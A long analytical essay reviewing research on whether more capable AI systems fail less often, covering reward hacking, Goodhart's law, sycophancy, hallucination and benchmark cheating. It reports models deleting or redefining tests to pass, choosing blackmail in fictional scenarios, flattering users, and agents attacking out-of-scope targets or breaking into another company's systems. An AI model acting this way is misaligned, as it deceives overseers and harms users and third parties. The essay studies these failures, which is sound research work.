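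Johnson and colleagues accept that no advance test can fully establish that a system is wise, and they conclude that society should integrate such systems slowly. They also argue that trying to build wise AI is better than continuing to build more capable systems without wisdom, although they concede that it would be riskier than halting AI progress altogether. They offer reassurance partly by saying that in the medium term AI will remain a tool for people to work with instead of acting autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with their observation that AI systems increasingly act as agents, since a coding agent that works through the night has to use whatever judgement its training gave it.

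## What happens when a flawed objective is optimised harder

A developer who lets an agent work overnight has no exact measure of what she wanted, so she can't easily tell whether a more capable agent would have served her better. Researchers can avoid this problem in a mathematical model or simulation by writing down the true objective, giving the agent a flawed version, and then increasing the agent's capability while holding everything else fixed. If the tendency claim is right, stronger agents should usually score higher on the true objective, even though they are pursuing the flawed one.

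"Capability" covers at least three capacities, and the experiments don't all vary the same one:

- **Searching for high scores** means finding actions that the stated measure rates highly.
- **Modelling the world** means predicting what those actions will do.
- **Judging outcomes** means telling whether a result is good by the true objective.

A coding agent might search well enough to discover that deleting tests raises its score, and model the world well enough to predict the bugs that follow. Neither ability is enough for it to judge that the bugs matter. When developers train language models, they often use a separate model as the judge, so researchers can improve either the judge or the agent without changing the other.

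### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. Resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to take resources from the things its objective omits.

Suppose people have ten units to divide between two goods, $a$ and $b$. The true value of a division is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The machine's objective is only $\sqrt{a}$, and it starts with 2 units in $a$ and 8 in $b$.

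| Units moved | $a$ | $b$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If capability is the number of units a machine can move, a machine that can move three is ideal. One that can move six leaves people no better off than they were without it, and one that can move all eight leaves them worse off. Someone who tested only the weaker machines would find that capability helped, and might wrongly expect more of it to keep helping.

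Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much stronger result, that true value can end up below any level anyone cares to name. The proof needs several assumptions:

- True value and the use of resources both rise continuously with every attribute.
- The proxy never changes, rises with each attribute it includes, and omits at least one.
- The machine keeps going until it has pushed the proxy as high as it can go.
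- Every extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded) for every level $u$.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The toy case fails the last condition because $b$ can't go below zero, so true value stops falling at 3.16. Now suppose $b$ can go negative, with each unit below zero subtracting 1 from true value. Lowering $b$ to −10 lets the machine raise $a$ to 20, and true value falls to about −5.5. If $b$ has no lower limit, neither does true value. Compactness matters too. If a unit of $a$ were always worth exactly as much as a unit of $b$, the machine could move everything into $a$ without reducing true value.

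The machine in this model can do harm without having any false beliefs. Better search moves it further along the table, and a better model of the world wouldn't prevent the harm, because its objective doesn't include $b$.

It can help if the machine leaves the omitted attributes as they are, although in the toy case this would also prevent the useful move to (5, 5). Alternatively, people could keep revising the proxy. At (2, 8) a little more $a$ is worth twice as much as a little more $b$, so $a$ is the right target for the moment, and at (5, 5) people should switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the proxy this way works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in, so people would need to step in more often with a faster machine.

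Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the worry to advanced systems by giving conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably leads to catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as a machine that can move only three units does best in the table. Their result also depends on the objective staying fixed. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can usually correct them by changing the objective.

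### When to call it hacking

Definitions of reward hacking differ over how much has to go wrong for a model's behaviour to count. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a model raise its reward by exploiting shortcuts. This definition is easy to apply if everyone agrees on what counts as a shortcut.

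A definition that Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed in 2025 doesn't need that agreement. It starts from a reference policy, an agent that already behaves acceptably, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward for that agent. Reward hacking means optimising the proxy until the true reward is lower than the reference agent's. Suppose the reference agent in the toy case leaves the units at (2, 8), for a true reward of 4.24. A machine that moves five units has gone past the best point, but this isn't reward hacking because its true reward is still higher, at 4.38. Moving seven units is reward hacking, because the true reward falls below 4.24.

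Designers are unlikely to solve this problem by choosing an unhackable proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 finding that, under a natural definition, a nontrivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Designers who could specify that ranking would have little need for a proxy.

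*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the problem to compression. A reward signal reduces a complicated set of human aims to something much simpler, and a flexible model then finds behaviour that earns the same reward without meeting those aims. On this account, the model's greater flexibility and the signal's crudeness both contribute to the problem, and models and reward signals could improve at different rates.

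### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975: once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate some of them with a proxy that gives longer answers higher marks:

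- **Regressional.** The proxy is the true value plus noise, so picking the highest scores partly picks lucky ones.
- **Extremal.** Longer answers are better over the usual range, but the relationship breaks down for very long ones.
- **Causal.** Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial.** The agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

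The regressional version has a simple formula. Let $X$ be the true value and $Z$ independent noise, both following bell curves with an average of zero, and let the proxy be $\hat{X} = X + Z$. An option with a proxy score of $\hat{x}$ then has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has half the variance of the true value, an option that scores 3 is worth 2 on average. This is disappointing but not harmful, since options with higher scores still have higher true values on average. This kind of noise therefore can't explain why true value would fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to the extremal version, in which stronger search reaches cases that the proxy measures poorly.

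### Traffic, insulin and a pacifist aeroplane

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the idea on reinforcement learning agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

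| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did true reward fall in larger agents? | Was the shift sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health counts too little | No | No |
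| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

When the objective is average speed, the agent's behaviour shifts suddenly as its network gets larger. The agent controls some cars that have to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks learn to merge them, which slows the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks learn to park their cars on the ramp and never merge. Average speed rises because the many cars on the highway move faster, but the people in the parked cars never get to work and the average commute gets much longer. The smaller networks' scores did not indicate that this would happen. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating a trend is not enough to keep such systems safe.

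In most of the environments, the proxy correlated clearly and positively with the true reward, even for fully trained agents, so a designer who checked it against ordinary behaviour would probably have approved it.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that undervalued smooth movement raised the true reward and then lowered it, although using larger networks hadn't had this effect. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent more accurate information about the epidemic, but the true reward fell slightly. Longer training and finer control mostly strengthen search, while more testing improves the agent's knowledge of the world. None of these changes improved the agent's judgement of outcomes, because the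 flawed reward remained its only standard.

Of the results here, the shooting penalty best supports the tendency claim. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, and this raised both rewards because they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. Even so, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

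Two of the five failures also depend on what the experimenters chose to call the true reward, and the agents' behaviour in these is easier to defend than in the traffic failures. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which Pan and colleagues count as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular. In the insulin case, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, with insulin priced at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Some patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk.

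All these agents were small networks that learned one task from scratch, and none had been trained on text about what commuters want. The experiments are therefore good evidence about search without understanding, but they provide little evidence about a system that could work out what its designers meant.

### A curve for language models

Gao and colleagues studied the same question in language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. The language model that writes the answers, called the policy, is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. Asking people to judge every result would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller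 proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. They measured how far each method had moved the policy's answers from where they started by $d$, the square root of a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The gold score then followed these curves:

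$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly it starts to hurt. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when picking from about 150 answers. If a better proxy cut $\beta$ to 0.2, the peak would rise to 1.25, at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve using up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000, which is a harder test than fitting data they already had.

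Improving the proxy reward model consistently helped. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the policy could optimise harder before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This result is more favourable to the tendency claim than the traffic experiments are, because the larger policy was better overall and exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of policy. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate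 a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so greater capacity can protect against the crudest shortcuts.

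### Larger policies and the same bad reward

Newer experiments with larger models have mostly confirmed that size helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions against the same weak judge. That judge gave all three similar scores, while a panel of three much stronger models scored the larger policies higher. But the larger policies also exploited the weak judge, so the problem is not limited to small models.

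*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for models of 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer safety questions about images. Hacking became less common as the models grew, but the poorer reward's signal pointed the wrong way at every size, and the largest model had a "worse rate" of 54.9% with that reward. The better reward cut its worse rate to 26.4%, though the model still hacked 11.9% of the time. Developers therefore couldn't rely on size to make up for a bad reward.

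A larger language model usually knows more, predicts better and starts from better answers, so it is hard to tell which capacity produced an improvement. The 2025 paper *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* comes closer to isolating search by comparing models that write out their reasoning before they answer with models that don't. In one experiment, the models received a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Both kinds ended up using the word almost all the time, but the reasoning models exploited the reward sooner, and their extra thought did not lead them to question whether the word should be rewarded.

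Model size can also change the effect of a training method. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined models with deliberately implanted flaws, including reward hacking. Training for consistency reduced hacking in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs on models of 70 billion parameters, where hacking rose by 23% on average. The suggested explanation is that larger models carry out a hacking strategy more coherently, so consistency training makes the strategy more stable. The larger models had only ten runs for each flaw, so the result is a reason to repeat such tests at every size but does not yet establish a general rule.

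In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five recent models tested hacked more as the tasks got harder. When models are compared on the same task, a stronger model may therefore behave better partly because it finds the task easier.

### Better judges and better information

Making the judge more capable may not prevent the harm that stronger search can do, even though a better judge consistently helped Gao and colleagues. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether eight openly available reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, could pick a good answer over one designed to exploit them. On average, they picked the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of attack. Removing the hedges from an answer was an especially effective attack, and against it one 3-billion-parameter model picked the good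 answer only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance.

This is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, because they compared reward models of one design trained on the same data, while the models in *HARVE* differ in design and training as well as size. A larger reward model is better when everything else is equal, but its training data can matter more than its size.

An older theoretical paper explains why. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent whose reward signal is sometimes false. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They distinguish the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ of a state $s$ from the reward the agent observes there:

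$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big),$$

where the function $C_s$ describes any corruption in that state. The agent sees only $\hat{R}$.

Unless the possible corruption is limited in some way, no agent can do well in every case. For any set of true rewards, there is a reversed set, with good and bad swapped, and a pattern of corruption that produces the same observations. So the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a person wants something or its opposite.

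Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states were corrupt, that good states were common, and that the agent could reach any state and stay there. An ordinary agent that maximised the observed reward could still do almost as badly as possible. So could an agent that tried to maximise the true reward and treated the observed one only as evidence. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent could lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step in the long run. These ideal agents reason perfectly from what they observe, so greater intelligence would not have helped. They failed because they could learn about the shower only by standing in it, where the sensor was broken.

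Richer information solves this problem. Suppose the robot can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen. If it knows that at most $q$ places give false reports, it needs reports from more than $2q$ places, or from one place known to be safe. With two unreliable places, reports from five places are enough, because at least three must be true. An agent that wants the true reward then loses nothing per step in the long run. Stories and careful human evaluations could supply such reports. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which underlies the off-switch game, is less reliable here, because an agent that watches a person in one situation mostly learns about situations close to it.

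An agent that cares only about the sensor reading would still go back to the shower, no matter how many people it asked. Information helps only if the agent uses it to correct its objective, and someone has to tell the agent which reports to trust or how many might be false.

Where richer information isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less hard. A "quantilising" agent chooses at random among all the states that score above some threshold, instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the earlier assumptions hold, its average loss is no more than about 0.06 per step. This works because false readings are rare among the many good ones, whereas a maximiser picks the highest reading even if it is false.

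Aouad and colleagues have now estimated how much information about preferences a given amount of optimisation needs. In their theoretical model, the best possible improvement in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much the quality of answers varies, $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point (measured by KL divergence), $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $2.9\sigma$, and 300,000 allow at most $4.2\sigma$, however well the policy uses them. Optimising beyond the point where $K$ equals the logarithm can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

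They tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew about as slowly as the formula implies. The exact shape is less certain, because for the smallest proxy a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm.

The ceiling assumes that the policy in the theoretical model starts with no information about which answers are better and learns about quality only from the comparisons. This assumption matters for the intelligence-completeness thesis because a language model has already learned a good deal about quality from human writing. It could in principle do better than the formula allows, but only by using what it had learned when the reward model scored a different answer higher.

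## Whether more capable language models fail less often

If greater capability makes language models more likely to act sensibly even when their training rewards something else, each generation should fail less often than the last. Chang rejects the thesis partly because sycophancy, hallucination (presenting invented facts as true), unfaithful accounts of reasoning and unsafe tool use have all persisted through three years of rapid progress. These failures may still have become rarer, as the tendency claim predicts. To find out, researchers have to give successive models the same test.

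### Sycophancy

OpenAI reported a large fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card (August 2025), the safety report released with the model, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, using scores like these as a reward, after withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. GPT-5 was also more capable, and the two scores can't show how much that contributed to the fall.

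A newer pair of models shows a smaller change. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5 an average sycophancy score of 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60, on a scale from 1 (least sycophantic) to 10. Opus 5's score could have fallen by at most 0.77, so the drop of 0.17 was about a fifth of the possible improvement. Anthropic, like OpenAI, was evaluating its own models.

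Independent tests are less encouraging. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight versions of Google's Gemini 350 prompts that invited flattery, false agreement or approval of bad conduct, and scored 8,830 responses from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). When the models weren't instructed to resist sycophancy, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3.0 improved on 2.5, but its best version averaged 1.42 over all conditions, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. Size didn't reliably help either, since the larger Pro version was more sycophantic than Flash in the 2.5 generation and slightly less so in 3.0.

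The study has weaknesses. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the version that scored best. The five people who checked a sample of its judgements included Keough himself and three members of his family. A DeepSeek model used as an outside judge mostly agreed with the Gemini judge, which makes the results slightly more credible.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used a broader sample, sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. To test whether sycophancy does harm, Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make decisions on matters such as investments and charitable giving. Their chatbot offered 63% more arguments for what a user was already inclined to do than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and made them more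 accurate on tasks that had a right answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it moved people less. So a knowledgeable chatbot can flatter its users and still leave them better off, and a sycophancy score alone doesn't measure that benefit.

### Invented facts

More capable models have hallucinated more on some tests and less on others. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (April 2025) includes PersonQA, a test of questions about people. The older o1 model hallucinated on 16% of them and o3 on 33%. OpenAI attributed the increase to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. *HalluHard* (2026), a test that uses long conversations, found that larger models within a generation hallucinated less. Rates fell steadily from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, and the largest of three Claude 4.5 models hallucinated least. Giving a model more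 time to reason did not consistently lower its rate.

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. These hallucinations are easy to check, and they are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier test on five newer models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, depending on the model. The best model in the earlier test, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best result had not improved, although the newer group did not include the most powerful models of 2026.

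*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) helps to explain why the results differ. It covers 17 models and two kinds of request that they should refuse. Some ask for code that theory shows to be impossible, such as a program that can always tell whether another program will ever stop. Others mention something that sounds real but doesn't exist, such as a made-up library. The hallucination rate on the theoretical requests fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest, but size made little difference on requests involving things that don't exist. A model can work out by reasoning that a task is impossible, but it can't work out whether somebody has published a library with a particular name. A wise programmer would look the library up, and doing so depends more on habit than on ability.

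Larger models may also handle their own mistakes worse. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that greater scale reduced the gaps in models' knowledge by a factor of up to 7, but increased how much their answers deteriorated after the first fabrication by a factor of up to 39. The proposed explanation is that a hallucination begins as a guess, which the model then builds on. *HalluHard* likewise found that models repeated their own false citations later in a conversation. If both results hold up, larger models will start inventing things less often but go further wrong once they do, which matters most in long tasks.

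### Unfaithful reasoning

Trends in unfaithful reasoning are the hardest to establish. The experiment in which models seldom mentioned the hints that had changed their answers covered only models from early 2025, so it can't show a trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives better evidence because it compares an older model with a newer one. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version.

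That is a real improvement, but probably not in faithfulness. Such a monitor can catch a model that tells the user it has run a test when its reasoning shows that it hasn't. It would miss reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer, as happened with the hints. Chang can therefore reasonably call this failure persistent, but these figures don't show whether it is becoming rarer.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

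Chang's test-deleting coding agent is hypothetical, but *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". To measure how often models cheat like this, the researchers took programming tasks from two existing collections and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the right answer is 2 but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. A model could pass only by cheating, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

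GPT-5 was the strongest model on the original tasks. It cheated 76% of the time when asked to repair a real software project in which one test's expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some methods were ingenious. Instead of editing a test, a model might redefine "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

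The wording of the instructions also strongly affected how often the models cheated. On short problems whose tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction, but only 1% of the time when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report any faulty test. The weaker o3's rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. This is good evidence for one part of the understanding argument, because the stronger model was better at doing what people meant once they had said it clearly. But similarly strict wording was less effective on the real software projects, where GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the contradictory tasks. Letting it hand the task back to a human cut that rate to 9%.

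### The record of 2026

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to obscure how capable a model was. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR (June 2026) gave estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and did not regard these figures as robust. This uncertainty makes it hard to place the model on a graph of misbehaviour against capability.

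The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated environment. It tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block misuse, turned off. Astra completed unrequested actions against targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's September 2026 article "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests". This is the clearest case here of a serious failure becoming more frequent from one model to the next.

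In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. METR concluded in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Earlier models could not have managed reward hacking on this scale. But incidents are reported without a count of the similar runs in which nothing went wrong, so they show how much damage a failure can do but not how often failures happen.

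In a later case, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). Again, a newer model was not trustworthy by default, though this time the developer found the problem before the public did.

### Capability and safety across many models

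Differences between two or three generations of models could easily be due to chance, so other researchers have looked for correlations across many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provided the method in *Safetywashing*. They gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in their results. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on various safety tests, scored so that higher always meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

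| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It commits few ethical violations in adventure games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The more capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of a model's tendencies measure something else, though they warn against relying on this distinction without checking it. The distinction matches Dung's between moral understanding and moral motivation. However, the models are old, and the largest were far weaker than current ones.

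Later studies of behaviour have mostly found weak relationships rather than negative ones. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents will use dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability, which would account for about 1% of the variation in safety.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how easily such results can mislead. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two exams. More capable models tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. A correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests also disappeared when they increased the number of models from seven to 18.

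The developer seems to matter more than capability. Among models with similar exam results, safety varied considerably between companies. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. If wisdom came with capability, models of similar ability should have behaved similarly, whichever company made them.

*MoReBench* (2025) comes closest to testing wisdom in the working sense. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. The criteria include whether a model identifies the people affected and weighs the trade-offs. A judge model then scored the written reasoning of 14 models. The correlations between these scores and four measures of general ability, including tests of mathematics and programming, ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. In each of five model families, a smaller model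 scored higher than the largest one.

These results are weaker than they look. With 14 models, the measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.36 to 0.67. Smaller models also wrote longer reasoning, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion. After a correction for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. For some commercial models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning. The study gives reason to doubt that skill at mathematics brings skill at moral reasoning, but it doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship between the two.

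There may be no single relationship between capability and failure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 tests and finds that those with the same capability label rank models in similar orders, while those with the same safety label often don't. "Safety" may cover several different things, so this disagreement need not mean that the safety tests are bad. A model could resist flattery but cheat on tests, and then whether more capable models are safer would depend on which safety test was used.

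### Consistent and erratic errors

More capable models might also fail in a different way. Someone worried about paperclip maximisers fears a system that pursues the wrong goal consistently, and a system that fails at random is more like faulty machinery. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

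$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

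Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy.

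Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a bad goal. This is some comfort to anyone who fears a scheming optimiser, but it isn't evidence of wisdom. An erratic agent can still delete the only copy of a file. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but an agent usually can't undo its first attempt to make a second.

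They also note that bias can arise because the model departs from its training objective, or because that objective departs from what the designers wanted. They believe their tasks involved little of the second problem, but they worry that it would come to dominate where objectives are poor. Suppose a bad objective adds 4 to a model's error at every level of capability, while erratic mistakes add 16 for a weak model and 1 for a strong one. The strong model's total error is 5 instead of 20, but the bad objective causes 80% of it instead of 20%. Both Chang and a defender of the tendency claim could cite the strong model as evidence.

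### Failures that people set out to fix

The most encouraging results concern failures that developers have deliberately worked to reduce. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reports that writing code just to satisfy particular tests fell by about two thirds compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, also found lower cheating rates in the newer Claude models, which supports this result. OpenAI's work on sycophancy is also consistent with this pattern.

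Some fixes need no training. In Keough's study, telling Gemini to put truth above agreement cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer instruction that made the model reason through several steps cut it only to 1.42. *Reliability Scales Inversely* reports that a correction applied as the model writes removed 35% to 74% of hallucinations in six models. These models could evidently do better than they usually did, as one would expect from Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition.

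More capable AI systems can also help people find fixes. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If this works more widely, more capable systems could reduce failure rates faster than human researchers can. This is a serious reason for optimism, and Chang's argument that failures persist doesn't address it. But the automated researchers worked on failures that somebody had already recognised, which is different from a model noticing for itself that it is pursuing a bad objective.

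### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

Developers usually change a new model's training data, safety training and the rules it is supposed to follow along with its capability, which makes the effect of capability hard to isolate. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, better general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks on the model's safeguards, a correlation of −0.47. After subtracting the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03, so a given model was not noticeably safer in the languages it knew best. The original correlation reflected differences between models and between languages, and the differences between models might be due to capability or to anything else their developers did.

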